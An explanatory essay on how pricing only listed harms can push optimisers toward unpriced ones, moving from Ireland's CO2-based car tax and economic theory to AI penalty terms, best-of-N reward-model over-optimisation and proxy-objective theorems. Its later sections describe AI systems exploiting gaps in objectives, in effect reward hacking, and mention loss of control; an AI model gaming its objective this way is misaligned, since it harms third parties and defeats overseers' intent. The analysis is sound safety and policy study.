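# Why pricing known harms may leave unpriced catastrophic actions open to optimisers

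## Prices on harm and the problem of unlisted harms

A price on harm is any charge that rises with the harm an agent does. Pollution taxes are a familiar example, and fines, damages and insurance premiums can work the same way. So can a term in an AI system's objective that lowers its score when it causes harm. The agent can still act as it likes if it accepts the charge. In most such schemes, someone lists the harms, decides how to measure them and sets a charge for each. But an agent can also respond to the charges by doing harm that is not on the list.

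Ireland ran into this problem when it changed its car taxes. On 1 July 2008 the government began taxing cars by the carbon dioxide (CO2) they emit per kilometre instead of by engine size. Buyers in the lowest band paid a registration tax of 14% of the car's price and then €100 a year; in the highest band they paid 36% and €2,000. Petrov and Ryan (2019), in *Vehicle Tax Design and Car Purchase Choices*, found that diesel's share of new cars jumped to about 80% within a month. They used British registrations to estimate what Irish buyers would have done without the reform, and concluded that it raised diesel's share by 18 to 29 percentage points and cut the average CO2 rating of new cars by 8 to 11 grams per kilometre.

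Diesel cars did well under the 2008 tax because it charged for CO2 but not for nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm local air quality. *Interactions between Climate and Local Air Pollution Policies* (Linn, 2016) explains that a diesel car emits about 20% less CO2 than an otherwise identical petrol car, but more NOx. European standards allowed diesels three times as much NOx as petrol cars, and diesels emitted substantially more on the road than in tests. Earlier work had projected that the reform would lower CO2 from Irish cars in 2020 by 7%. *Co-benefits?* (2013) projected that it would also leave NOx that year 28% higher than it would otherwise have been. NOx still fell in every scenario, but the reform slowed the fall. For Europe as a whole, the journal version of Linn's paper (Linn, 2019) estimated that the harm from extra NOx and particulates roughly offset the benefit of the lower CO2.

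The government eventually added a NOx charge to the registration tax, eleven and a half years after the gap opened. The charge has applied since 1 January 2020, according to *Calculating Vehicle Registration Tax (VRT)*, a guide from Revenue, the Irish tax authority. In a statement published by the Oireachtas (2021), the Irish parliament, the minister responsible cited the "harmful externalities" of exhaust gases other than CO2.

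Irish buyers caused this by comparing cars after tax, without needing to intend any harm to the air. In that respect they behaved as optimisers. An optimiser is an agent, human or artificial, that searches over possible actions and takes the one that scores best by its objective after charges. CO2 was a listed harm, meaning one that the scheme names, measures and charges for, while NOx was unlisted. Partial pricing means charging for some of the harms an agent can cause but not others, and a shift is a move from a listed harm to an unlisted one in response to the price.

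The Irish omission was mild, since regulators knew about NOx and already limited it by other means. Harder cases involve harms that are unlisted in the strict sense, which escape the charge because nobody foresaw, described or could measure them. If a powerful AI system, or the company that builds it, had to pay for known harms, it might likewise shift towards unpriced actions, some of which could be catastrophic. If so, it matters how much of the total risk a price list could cover and what could cover the rest.

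### Externalities and Pigou's tax

Economists call the exhaust gas in this story an externality, which is a cost or benefit to people who had no part in the decision that caused it. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) gives the standard example of a polluter that considers only its own costs and profits, and ignores the neighbours' health bills and the tourists who stay away. Because the polluter's private costs are lower than the costs to society, it produces too much.

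The British economist Arthur Pigou worked out the idea in 1920, though he did not use the word. *The Economics of Welfare* collected examples of what he called "uncharged disservices": factory smoke that dirties washing and damages buildings, rabbits from one estate that overrun the next, and motor cars that wear out the roads. He pointed out that the buyer and seller cannot solve such a problem by rewriting their contract, because the people harmed are not parties to it. The state can solve it by taxing the activity. Pigou also saw that real taxes do this unevenly. He wrote that Britain's petrol duty and motor-car licence tax, which paid for road upkeep, applied the principle "in a very incomplete and partial manner".

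Bargaining is one alternative to a tax. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people who suffer a harm can sometimes reach a deal with those who cause it, for instance by paying a polluter to stop. Helbling notes that this requires well-defined property rights, low negotiation costs and no large gaps in what each side knows. AI risk is poorly suited to such bargaining. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, observes that developers and their customers capture most of the benefits of more capable AI, while third parties, who amount to nearly everyone, bear most of the risk.

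A hypothetical example shows how Pigou's tax works. Two factories each emit five tonnes of smoke a week, and every tonne does €40 of harm to the neighbours. Each extra tonne costs a factory more to remove than the last, and factory B can remove smoke more cheaply than factory A.

| Tonne removed | Cost to factory A | Cost to factory B |
|---|---|---|
| First | €10 | €5 |
| Second | €20 | €10 |
| Third | €30 | €15 |
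| Fourth | €50 | €25 |
| Fifth | €70 | €35 |

With no tax, neither factory removes anything and the neighbours suffer €400 of harm. Now the state charges €40 a tonne, which equals the marginal harm, meaning the harm done by one more tonne. Factory A removes three tonnes for €60 and pays tax on the other two, because the fourth would cost €50 to remove and only €40 to emit. Factory B removes all five for €90. Society now bears €150 in cleaning costs and €80 in remaining harm, €230 altogether. (The tax itself only moves money from the factory to the state.)

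### Why economists often prefer prices to bans

A ban on smoke would do worse than the tax in this example. Cleaning would cost €270, including €120 for factory A to remove its last two tonnes, which would do the neighbours only €80 of harm. A uniform rule that made each factory remove four tonnes would leave as much smoke in the air as the tax does, but the cleaning would cost €165 instead of €150. The regulator would need to know both columns of costs to order the cheaper split directly, but it can set the tax knowing only that each tonne does €40 of harm.

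The core of the economists' case for pricing pollution is that the government doesn't need to know each firm's costs. Stavins (2001), in *Lessons From the American Experiment With Market-Based Environmental Policies*, writes that getting the least-cost result by direct command would require a separate standard for each source of pollution, based on cost information that governments do not have. He cites a survey of eight studies of air pollution in which conventional rules cost between 1.07 times (sulphates in the Los Angeles area) and 22 times (hydrocarbons at DuPont's American plants) as much as the cheapest way to the same result. A tax also gives a firm that has met any given target a reason to keep looking for cheap ways to cut pollution, since each further tonne removed lowers its tax bill, whereas a fixed standard gives it little reason to look.

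A price is attractive because it leaves the agent to search for the cheapest response. For Irish car buyers, that response was diesel. If factory A could wash its soot into a river for €15 a tonne, and nobody charged it for polluting the river, the €40 tax on smoke would give it a reason to do so.

Economists who write about taxing AI are aware of the problem. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of AI's harms and the taxes that might address them, Faivre and Cen (2026) explain that a taxpayer can respond to a corrective tax by doing less of the taxed activity, passing the cost on to customers, or substituting something else. Substitution helps, they write, as long as it lowers harm on net "rather than merely relocates it outside the tax base". The tax base is whatever the tax applies to, such as kilowatt-hours or litres of water. They also caution that corrective taxes work badly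 where social costs are hard to estimate, or where the state cannot make the charge depend on everything that affects the expected harm.

### The forms a price can take

A tax charges for each unit of something measurable. A fine punishes a breach of a rule, and it acts as a price on harm when it increases with the damage. After an injury, a court can order whoever caused it to pay damages to compensate the victim. An insurer charges a premium before any harm occurs, based on how much harm it estimates the customer is likely to cause, so a customer who can show it is careful may pay less.

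A penalty term does the same job inside an AI system. Developers build or train many systems to maximise a score, and they can subtract something from that score for each kind of damage:

score = task reward − p₁h₁ − p₂h₂ − …

Here each h is a measurement of one harm, and each p is the price on that harm, in lost score rather than money. A warehouse robot with penalties for collisions and dropped parcels gets the same score whether or not it parks in front of the fire exit, because no h measures blocked exits.

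Penalty terms of this sort charge for named harms, as do Ireland's car tax and pollution taxes generally. Other schemes charge for any harm that occurs. The main example is strict liability, which makes people pay for injuries they cause even if they were careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil illustrates it with a neighbour's pet tiger that bites off someone's hand. The owner owes compensation despite having taken reasonable precautions, and no one had to list tiger bites as a harm beforehand. Insurance can work either way, depending on whether the policy names the events it covers. Weil wants to combine these approaches for AI. A Harvard College (2026) notice for one of his talks describes strict liability, compulsory insurance that scales with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks. Unlisted harms are mainly a problem for schemes that charge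 only for named harms. Liability for any harm has other weaknesses, including that the defendant may be unable to pay.

Legislators and policy researchers are seriously discussing prices on AI, although mostly to raise revenue or address ordinary harms. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) covers levies on data centres, chips, data, AI companies and automation. In September, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* on a bill that would put an excise tax on tokens, the small chunks of text that language models process. Virginia's lawmakers have approved a tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, which Faivre and Cen describe as apparently the first of its kind in the United States.

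### The company and the AI system

A price affects two kinds of optimiser in different ways. The first is the company that builds AI. Its objective is roughly profit, which taxes, fines, damages and premiums all reduce. It can also respond in ways that do not involve its products, by lobbying over how the law defines the tax base, moving its computing abroad, or going bankrupt.

The other is the AI system, which has no financial accounts, so a tax on its developer affects it only through what the developer then trains or instructs it to do. The system responds directly to its objective, including any penalty terms. A company can also use an AI system to find the cheapest lawful response to a tax.

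Neither companies nor trained AI systems are perfect optimisers. Companies are made up of people with habits, scruples and limited time. Stavins found that most American firms had not reorganised to exploit the savings that pollution markets offered. Their environmental departments were practised at complying with rules and avoiding trouble, and continued to work that way. Experiments are needed to determine how closely a trained AI system fits the definition of an optimiser.

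Some arguments apply to both companies and AI systems, while others apply mainly or only to one. The economics of partial pricing covers both, because it assumes only an agent that compares its options after charges. The theory of incomplete contracts, which are agreements that do not say what must happen in every possible situation, also covers both, because a statute leaves situations open for a company much as an objective does for an AI system. Escaping payment through bankruptcy is a problem with companies. The histories of banks, polluters and drug makers are also evidence about companies, and in most of that history human staff searched for the options. Arguments about what happens as optimisation gets stronger apply first to AI systems, and to companies to the extent that they come to rely on such systems. Tests for unpenalised side effects or cheating provide evidence only about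 AI systems.

### What counts as catastrophic

Faivre and Cen describe catastrophic risks as risks of high-impact, irreversible damage from AI development. Their examples are loss of control, in which AI systems turn on humanity, and severe misuse, such as using AI to develop bioweapons that wipe out significant populations. This definition sets no threshold in deaths or money, and it excludes many serious harms, including most of those in their own survey, such as higher electricity bills near data centres, biased hiring and lost privacy.

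Ireland fixed its tax after people noticed the NOx. The government added a charge, which buyers of new cars have faced ever since. A society can make this kind of repair only if it is still able to act after the harm first occurs, which is why irreversibility matters. Faivre and Cen cite the unrestricted availability of frontier models without safeguards as an irreversible harm, and suggest that charges for such harms should fall early, on the activity that produces them, rather than on later use.

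They also call the probability and expected harm of catastrophes "inherently speculative", so a regulator has no obvious counterpart to the €40 in the factory example. This difficulty arises even for catastrophes that everyone would list, such as an engineered pandemic. A catastrophe that nobody has thought of yet would have no price.

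## What an optimiser does when only some harms carry a price

With a single listed harm, an optimiser gives each action this score:

score = payoff − (price × listed harm)

Unlisted harm does not enter the score, although other people still suffer it. The result for society is:

net benefit = payoff − listed harm − unlisted harm

The charge is missing from the second line because, like the smoke tax, it only moves money from the agent to the state. If all figures are in euros, Pigou's tax sets the price at 1, so the agent pays one euro for each euro of listed harm.

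Suppose an AI company can release a product in three ways. Plan A earns the most, but the product makes many small mistakes that customers report and courts can value. Under plan B, the product makes few such mistakes but is free to act in ways that could lead to a disaster nobody has described. Under plan C, the product is slower and more limited. The figures are invented and are in millions of euros.

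| Plan | Payoff | Listed harm | Unlisted harm | Score at price 0 | Score at price 1 | Score at price 5 | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 0 | 100 | 20 | −300 | 20 |
| B | 70 | 10 | 500 | 70 | 60 | 20 | −440 |
| C | 50 | 5 | 0 | 50 | 45 | 25 | 45 |

With no price, the company chooses A and society gains 20. At a price of 1, it chooses B and society loses 440. A regulator who looked only at listed harm would see it fall from 80 to 10 and might consider the price a success. If the price had covered both harms, the scores would have matched the last column and the company would have chosen C.

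A higher price on listed harm alone can also lead to C. B overtakes A once the price passes about 0.43, and C overtakes B once it passes 4. B carries 10 of listed harm and C only 5, so each increase in the price lowers B's score twice as much as C's. But a regulator who doesn't know about B's unlisted harm has no obvious reason to charge more than four times the harm it can see. The price also has an upper limit, because above 10 even C scores below zero, and a company free to stay out of the market would do so.

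This remedy works only because B does some listed harm. If B did none, it would score 70 at every price, while C could never score more than 50. Any price above 0.375 would then move the company from A to B, but no price on listed harms would move it to C.

The 500 could be the average loss from a one-in-a-thousand chance of a €500 billion disaster, rather than a certain loss. The company might then follow plan B for years without any sign of trouble.

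### When a price causes a shift

The company leaves A for B when the charges it saves are worth more than the payoff it gives up:

price × (listed harm of A − listed harm of B) > payoff of A − payoff of B

In the example, B saves 70 of listed harm and costs 30 of payoff, so the switch happens at any price above 30/70.

A shift therefore requires an unlisted action that serves the same goal as the listed one. A diesel car did the same job for an Irish family as a petrol car. The agent must also know about the unlisted action and be able to carry it out. Irish dealers already sold diesels, which is partly why buyers could respond within a month. Better optimisers search more widely and find more such actions, so they meet this condition more easily. Finally, the saving in charges must cover any loss in payoff from switching. If B earned only 20, the company would not choose it at a price of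 1.

To be chosen, the unlisted action must also score higher than every cleaner alternative. Plan C loses to B at a price of 1 because its payoff is too low. If C paid 66 instead of 50, it would score 61 against B's 60, and the company would go straight to the safe plan at the same price. So anything that makes safe options more profitable, such as cheaper safety technology, can prevent a shift to B even if nobody has identified B's harm.

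A shift can still leave society better off. Moving from A to B gives up 30 of payoff and avoids 70 of listed harm, a gain of 40 before counting unlisted harm. If B's unlisted harm were 10, society would still gain 30. The price is worse than no price only if B's unlisted harm exceeds 40.

### When harms rise and fall together

Now suppose that A carries the unlisted harm of 500 and B carries none. With no price, the company still chooses A, and society loses 480. A price of 1 on listed harm moves the company to B, and society gains 60. The price prevents the unlisted harm even if nobody knows about it. Leaving harms unpriced therefore doesn't protect against unlisted ones, because an optimiser that faces no charges ignores every harm.

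Economists call two harms complements if a higher price on one reduces both, and substitutes if it reduces one and increases the other. Carbon dioxide and other air pollutants are often complements. As *Cooling the Planet, Clearing the Air* explains, policies that cut CO2 can also cut particulates, nitrogen oxides and toxic air pollutants, and valuation studies suggest that these side benefits may be about as large as the benefit of lower carbon emissions. The improvement in air quality per tonne of CO2 avoided can vary widely between plants.

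In Ireland, though, CO2 and NOx were substitutes. The relation between two harms depends on how the agent can respond to the price. Burning less fuel reduces both pollutants, but changing engines can reduce one while increasing the other.

The same is probably true of AI. A developer charged for reported accidents might test more thoroughly or release its product more slowly, which may also lower risks that nobody has listed. But it might instead route the work through a system whose mistakes are harder to trace, which may raise those risks. Listed and unlisted harms could also be unrelated across the available plans, and then pricing the listed harms would leave the unlisted ones unchanged on average.

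But there is reason to expect some substitution, because plans often achieve high payoffs by shifting harm onto other people. Among plans of this kind with equally high payoffs, those that do little listed harm will tend to do more unlisted harm. The factory that washes its soot into the river to avoid the smoke tax is one example. This argument is much weaker where high payoffs come from better technology or management.

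### The theory of the second best

The worst result in the three-plan example comes from charging exactly what the listed harm costs, which is the price Pigou would recommend. The general theory of second best, published by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster in 1956, offers an explanation. An economy uses its resources efficiently only if it meets many conditions, including that prices reflect the full cost of what people do. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if an economy cannot meet one of these conditions, there is no general reason to think that meeting the others will help. Wiens (2019) describes the theory as a warning against pursuing efficiency sector by sector. In the example, the unmet condition is a price on B's unlisted harm.

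Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, summarises an example about trade from the original paper. A small country makes only one good, X, and imports Y and Z at fixed prices. It has a duty on Z that it cannot change, so its people buy too much X and too little Z. If that duty did not exist, the best duty on Y would be zero. Since it does exist, the best duty on Y depends on how people use the three goods:

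- If they consume Y together with X, the duty on Y should be higher than the duty on Z, because it discourages them from buying X.
- If Y is a substitute for both X and Z, the duty on Y should lie between zero and the duty on Z.
- If they consume Y together with Z, the government should subsidise Y, because that brings back some of the lost purchases of Z.

A similar rule holds for prices on harm when the agent adjusts its behaviour in small steps. Suppose that each euro of listed harm it avoids adds k euros of unlisted harm. At a price of p, the agent will give up as much as p euros of payoff to avoid one more euro of listed harm. Society gains 1 − p from that last step and loses k. The two balance when:

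best price = 1 − k

If the agent's response has no effect on unlisted harm, k is zero and Pigou's price of 1 is right. The price should be higher than 1 if the harms are complements, which makes k negative, and lower if they are substitutes. When k is greater than 1, the best price is negative, so society should subsidise the listed harm, much as the government subsidises Y in the trade example. Linn's estimate of the damage from Europe's diesels corresponds to an average k of about 1. On that estimate, there is little reason to tax cars' CO2 alone.

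The rule doesn't cover an agent that jumps between very different plans, as the company does in moving from A to B. For such an agent, a price well above 1 can work because it pushes the agent past B to a plan with little harm of either kind. In both cases, the regulator also needs information it may not have. It can estimate k for NOx, but not for a harm nobody has thought of.

Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston tried to limit the theory's reach in 1965, pointing out that if two parts of the economy do not affect each other, a distortion in one gives no reason to depart from the usual rules in the other. Lipsey accepts the logic, but writes that he knows of few, if any, cases where such separation has been shown empirically. For a price list, separation would mean that nothing the agent does to avoid the charge affects its unlisted harm. That is plausible for some pairs of harms, such as an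 AI company's water use and its chatbot's libels, but much less plausible when both harms result from the same decision about how to build or release a system.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng offers another defence of the usual rules. He argues that when policymakers can't tell which way the side effects will go, their best policy is still to apply the ideal rule wherever they can. This is reasonable if the unknown effects are about as likely to be good as bad, and of similar size either way, but for catastrophic harms the sizes may be very different. In a reply to Ng, Lipsey maintains that a policy's effect on welfare, or on any other objective, varies with its context. He still recommends that governments make piecemeal improvements, case by case, based on theory, evidence and a good deal of judgement.

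### Models with several pollutants

Later economists built models in which one pollutant has a price and another has a different price, or none. In *Multiple Pollutants, Uncovered Sectors, and Suboptimal Environmental Policies*, Fullerton and Karney (2014) examined how raising a carbon tax affects emissions of sulphur dioxide, a local air pollutant that coal-fired power plants emit along with CO2. If sulphur dioxide is also taxed, its emissions can rise or fall. If the government instead issues a fixed number of permits for it, and the limit binds, total sulphur dioxide emissions stay the same, so the carbon tax has no effect on welfare through sulphur dioxide.

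Fullerton and Karney (2018) explain in *Multiple Pollutants, Co-Benefits, and Suboptimal Environmental Policies* that whether a change in the second pollutant is good or bad depends partly on whether its price is above or below the damage it does. If polluters already pay for all the damage, a little more or less of the pollutant makes no net difference to society. An unlisted harm has a price of zero, so any increase in it is a pure loss and any decrease a pure gain. Using plausible figures for electricity in the United States, they calculated that the side benefits of a carbon tax would be larger than its direct benefits, so in that industry at least, the harms mostly decrease together.

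The result about permits suggests that a fixed limit on the second harm would stop a price on the first from increasing it. Europe's emission standards for cars were a limit of this kind, though with gaps. People have to identify and measure a harm before they can limit it, so limits help with known harms that are hard to price, but not with unforeseen ones.

A price may also cover a harm in some places but not in others. A carbon tax in one country may increase emissions elsewhere as customers buy more from untaxed producers, an effect economists call leakage. When Fullerton, Karney and Baylis discussed the European Union's carbon market in *Negative Leakage* (2011), it covered only about 40% of the Union's greenhouse gas emissions. They cite estimates of leakage under the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty that limited emissions from rich countries, that range from 10% to 130% of the original cut.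 Leakage above 100% would mean that the treaty raised global emissions.

Their own model shows that leakage can also be negative, so that a tax on one sector reduces emissions in the other as well. It has two sectors, each of which makes one good using carbon and a clean input such as capital. When the government raises the carbon tax on one sector, that sector's product becomes more expensive and consumers buy more of the other, which increases emissions there. But the taxed firms also replace carbon with capital, for example by building wind turbines. The economy has a fixed amount of capital, so they draw some of it away from the untaxed sector, which then produces and emits less. In symbols:

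change in the untaxed sector's emissions = a × c × t × (σ_U − σ_Y)

Here t is the proportional increase in the tax, a is the share of all capital that the taxed sector uses, and c is carbon's share of that sector's costs. The term σ_U measures how readily consumers switch between the two goods, and σ_Y measures how readily the taxed firms switch from carbon to capital. Leakage is negative whenever σ_Y is larger than σ_U. With a and c both one half, a 10% increase in the tax raises the untaxed sector's emissions by nearly 4% if σ_U is 1.5 and σ_Y is zero, and lowers them by nearly 4% if σ_U is 0.5 and σ_Y is 2.

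Electricity may be a case of the latter kind, because people keep buying it when the price rises and generators have other ways to produce it. But the model shows what is possible and does not measure actual leakage. *Can a Unilateral Carbon Tax Reduce Emissions Elsewhere?* cites estimates from larger models of the world economy that put leakage at 15% to 25% of the original cut, so the tax still lowers total emissions in those models.

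Baylis, Fullerton and Karney (2013), in *Leakage, Welfare, and Cost-Effectiveness of Carbon Policy*, used the same model to find when taxing carbon in one sector raises total emissions. This happens only if consumers switch between goods more readily than the taxed firms switch between inputs, and the untaxed sector uses more carbon relative to capital than the taxed one. Taxing the dirtier sector always lowers total emissions. They also found that negative leakage always comes with an economic loss, leaving aside the benefit of lower emissions, because people end up with less of both goods. Positive leakage can come with a gain if the tax corrects an earlier imbalance between the two sectors. The amount of leakage is therefore a poor guide to whether a partial price is worthwhile.

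A price on one harm could also draw an AI company's limited resources away from other work. If a new charge for privacy breaches takes engineers off a risky but uncharged product, unlisted harm falls, an effect that resembles negative leakage. If the charge takes them off research into hazards that nobody has yet identified, unlisted harm could rise even though the company's products have not changed.

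### The exchange under Erdil's post

The same disagreement came up in a discussion of *Liability regimes for AI*, which Ege Erdil posted on the online forum LessWrong in August 2024. The post is about who should pay when a product contributes to a harm, and uses gun sales as its main example. A user called jimmy objected that many externalities cannot be calculated, so people who try to price them focus on the part that seems calculable and may overlook the rest. If the two parts pull in opposite directions and the incalculable part is larger, he wrote, "you can end up worse off than if you had never tried." His comment appears on the LessWrong page *All of jimmy's Comments + Replies*, and Erdil's reply on *All of Ege Erdil's Comments + Replies*.

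Erdil replied that this was "correct as a conditional statement" but did not show that pricing some externalities is generally bad when many others are hard to price. In another reply, he rejected the idea that people should quantify nothing because some effects are hard to quantify. He also said there was no prior reason to expect the unpriced effects to be of the same order of magnitude.

jimmy replied that he had not made the general claim. He meant cases in which the effects that are hard to price lie on the other side. He also argued that uncertainty about their direction is no reason to ignore them. Nobody would accept twenty dollars from a stranger who then planned to spread rumours about them, he suggested, just because the rumours might turn out to be flattering.

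His gun example involves unpriced benefits, since courts can count shootings but not the attacks that armed citizens may have deterred. If a charge discouraged gun sales, society would lose those benefits. In the three-plan example, the charge adds an unpriced harm instead, but in both cases society gains from the charge's effect on priced harms and loses from its unpriced effects.

That arithmetic supports both jimmy and Erdil. At a price of 1, the company moves from A to B, and society ends up 460 worse off than with no price, which is the kind of case jimmy described. But the result depends on the conditions, as Erdil said. Without plan B, the same price would lead the company to choose C and leave society 25 better off. If A carried the unlisted harm and B did not, society would gain 540.

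A regulator usually has to choose without knowing which case it is in. Suppose it knows that A and C are free of unlisted harm, but cannot tell whether the company has a plan like B. A price of 1 gains 25 if the company has no such plan and loses 460 if it does, so the price is worthwhile only if the chance of such a plan is below about 5%. If B's unlisted harm were 50,000 instead of 500, the chance would have to be below about 1 in 2,000. Erdil is right that this is not a general case against partial pricing. But when the unlisted harm could be catastrophic, a regulator needs either strong evidence that the price won't make such a plan more attractive or some other way to prevent it.

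## Why stronger optimisation makes gaps in the list matter more

A stronger optimiser can examine more plans, so it is more likely to find a harmful one like plan B in the three-plan example. But it is more likely to choose a harmful plan only under certain conditions, which a simple model of search can help identify.

### A model of search

Suppose an optimiser draws plans at random, scores each by its payoff after charges and carries out the best one. One plan in a hundred does serious unlisted harm, which has no effect on its score. If harmful and harmless plans have the same distribution of payoffs, every plan is equally likely to score highest. The chosen plan therefore has a 1% chance of being harmful whether the optimiser examines a hundred plans or a hundred thousand, so stronger optimisation alone does not raise the risk.

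Now suppose that harmful plans have a fatter upper tail, meaning that more of them pay exceptionally well. Let payoffs follow exponential distributions, with a mean of 1 for harmless plans and 2 for harmful ones. The best of n draws from an exponential distribution with mean m has an expected value of:

m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

Once n is large, each tenfold increase in search adds about 2.3 to the best harmless payoff and 4.6 to the best harmful one.

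| Plans searched | Harmful plans among them | Expected best harmless payoff | Expected best harmful payoff | Chance that the best plan is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5.2 | 2.0 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 7.5 | 5.9 | 24% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9.8 | 10.4 | 55% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 12.1 | 15.0 | 87% |

A small search usually selects a harmless plan because 99% of plans are harmless. A large search is more likely to select a harmful one, even though the proportion is the same, because harmful plans' scores have a fatter tail.

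Harmful plans may well have the fatter tail if the highest payoffs come from shifting harm onto other people. But if the highest payoffs come from better technology, harmless plans may have the fatter tail, and then more search makes the chosen plan safer.

Harmful plans don't need to pay better on average, as they do in the table. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, studied a similar contest between right and wrong answers. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and a second model, called a reward model, picks the one it scores highest. If scores follow bell curves, and right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers the wider spread, more sampling helps at first and then hurts. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly:

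N = exp[(difference in means)² ÷ (2 × (difference in spreads)²)]

Suppose harmless plans score one point higher on average than harmful ones and have a standard deviation of 1. Harmful plans catch up at about 3,000 plans if their standard deviation is 1.25, and at about 270,000 if it is 1.2. The formula is only a rough guide and ignores how common each kind of plan is, but it shows how sensitive the turning point is to small differences in spread, which a regulator would struggle to measure.

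### Why tests of weaker optimisers can miss the problem

Research on this effect often starts from Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that pushing a measure too far may be useless for the true goal or harmful to it, depending on the tail of the error (the gap between the measure and the goal).

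Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out what happens as N grows if true value has upper and lower limits and the error is independent of it. With bell-curve errors, the result keeps improving. With somewhat fatter-tailed errors (a Laplace distribution), the improvement levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, the result eventually falls back to the value of a random choice, because an extreme score then reflects a large error and is almost no guide to true value.

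The error in a price scheme is unlikely to be independent of true value. At a price of 1, the gap between an agent's score and the net benefit to society equals the unlisted harm, so the plans with the largest errors are often the worst ones. Gui and colleagues found that when errors vary most among the least valuable options, even bell-curve errors can make the result worse than a random choice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that without independence, over-optimisation can be harmful even if large errors are very rare. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes an extreme case in which the expected value of the true goal falls without limit.

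A fault of this kind can stay hidden until the search is large enough. If it affects only the top fraction d of plans, ranked by score, the chance that the chosen plan is one of them is:

1 − (1 − d)ᴺ

With d at one in 10,000, that chance is about 1% for a search of 100 plans and 63% for a search of 10,000. A regulator who tested the weaker optimiser would probably see nothing wrong. Gui and colleagues conclude that no test can show that it is safe to search more options than the test covered. In their tests on real reward models, such failures were rare and all occurred in code generation, but those tests used only 32 answers per question.

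### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a robot that changes the world step by step, rather than an optimiser that picks from a random set of plans.

In the model, the world has L attributes that people value, such as clean air or free time, and people's utility increases with each of them. Resources are limited, so a cost function that also increases with each attribute determines which combinations are possible. Each attribute has a minimum value. People give the robot a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for everything they care about but covers only some of the attributes. The robot then improves the proxy as far as it can. An unlisted harm, in this model, is a fall in an attribute that the proxy leaves out.

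Their Theorem 1 states that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor. To prove this, suppose the robot has settled on a state where one missing attribute is still above its floor. Lowering that attribute slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy. The robot could then use those resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes, which would increase its score. So the state was not the best available, and the robot would not have settled there.

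The paper's main example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about four attributes: ad revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. Ad revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers choose ad revenue plus engagement quality as the proxy.

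Suppose that each attribute has a floor of zero and that the site starts with values of 1, 1, 7 and 7. The robot might then take this path:

| Stage | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point for people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Back to the initial utility | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
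| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy is a good guide for much of this path, and anyone watching the site would see it improve. True utility then falls as the robot keeps going. The last increase in the proxy, from 14 to 14.1, lowers people's utility by almost 2 points.

### How far utility can fall

People in this example end up worse off than they began, but not disastrously so. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. It requires that, for any level of utility, the set of states that satisfy the resource limit and provide at least that much utility is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

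If this condition holds, fully optimising any incomplete proxy leaves utility at or below any chosen level, however low, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough. Among the states that provide at least the chosen level of utility, compactness guarantees that one has the highest proxy score. If the robot can still lower a missing attribute from that state, it can use the freed resources to raise the score further, and the new state must then provide less than the chosen level of utility. If the condition fails, the robot can fully optimise at least one incomplete proxy without driving utility down in this way.

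"Arbitrarily low" utility therefore requires missing attributes that can fall far enough. An example from Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper about the model, shows how much the floor matters. The world has two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y), and true utility is their sum. The resource limit is:

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The robot maximises only happiness, its proxy for people's utility. If beauty cannot fall below 0, happiness and utility both reach 4.25. Lowering that limit to −10 raises happiness by 0.07, to 4.32, but reduces utility by almost 10, to −5.7.

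Neth points out that a high floor can also prevent any loss. With a floor of zero, people's utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if they start with 3 of each attribute, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if they start with 2 of each. Neth also objects that compactness rules out every utility function with a lower limit, although a proxy can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance instead. It holds if some missing attribute is above its floor today and every possible world with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. Full optimisation then makes people worse off than when they started, though not without limit. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the website's users end up worse off even though the website does not meet it. The website fails the condition because a site with no diversity and 5.8 of everything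 else would have a utility of 17.3.

Actual Balance suits catastrophic risk better than compactness does. If the missing attribute is the number of people alive, for instance, its minimum is zero, and hardly anyone would say that gains in other attributes could make up for the finite but enormous loss of reaching it.

### Trade-offs and partial optimisation

Both of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems assume strict trade-offs, meaning that giving up some of any attribute always frees resources for the others. But some attributes help to produce others. A company needs healthy workers to make a profit, so it has reason to protect their health to some extent even if profit is its only objective.

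The assumption may eventually hold even for attributes that usually improve together. A power company that has to cut CO2 might begin with measures that also clean the air. Once it has used those up, which a weak optimiser might never do, the only cuts left may be ones that make the air dirtier, as diesel did in Ireland.

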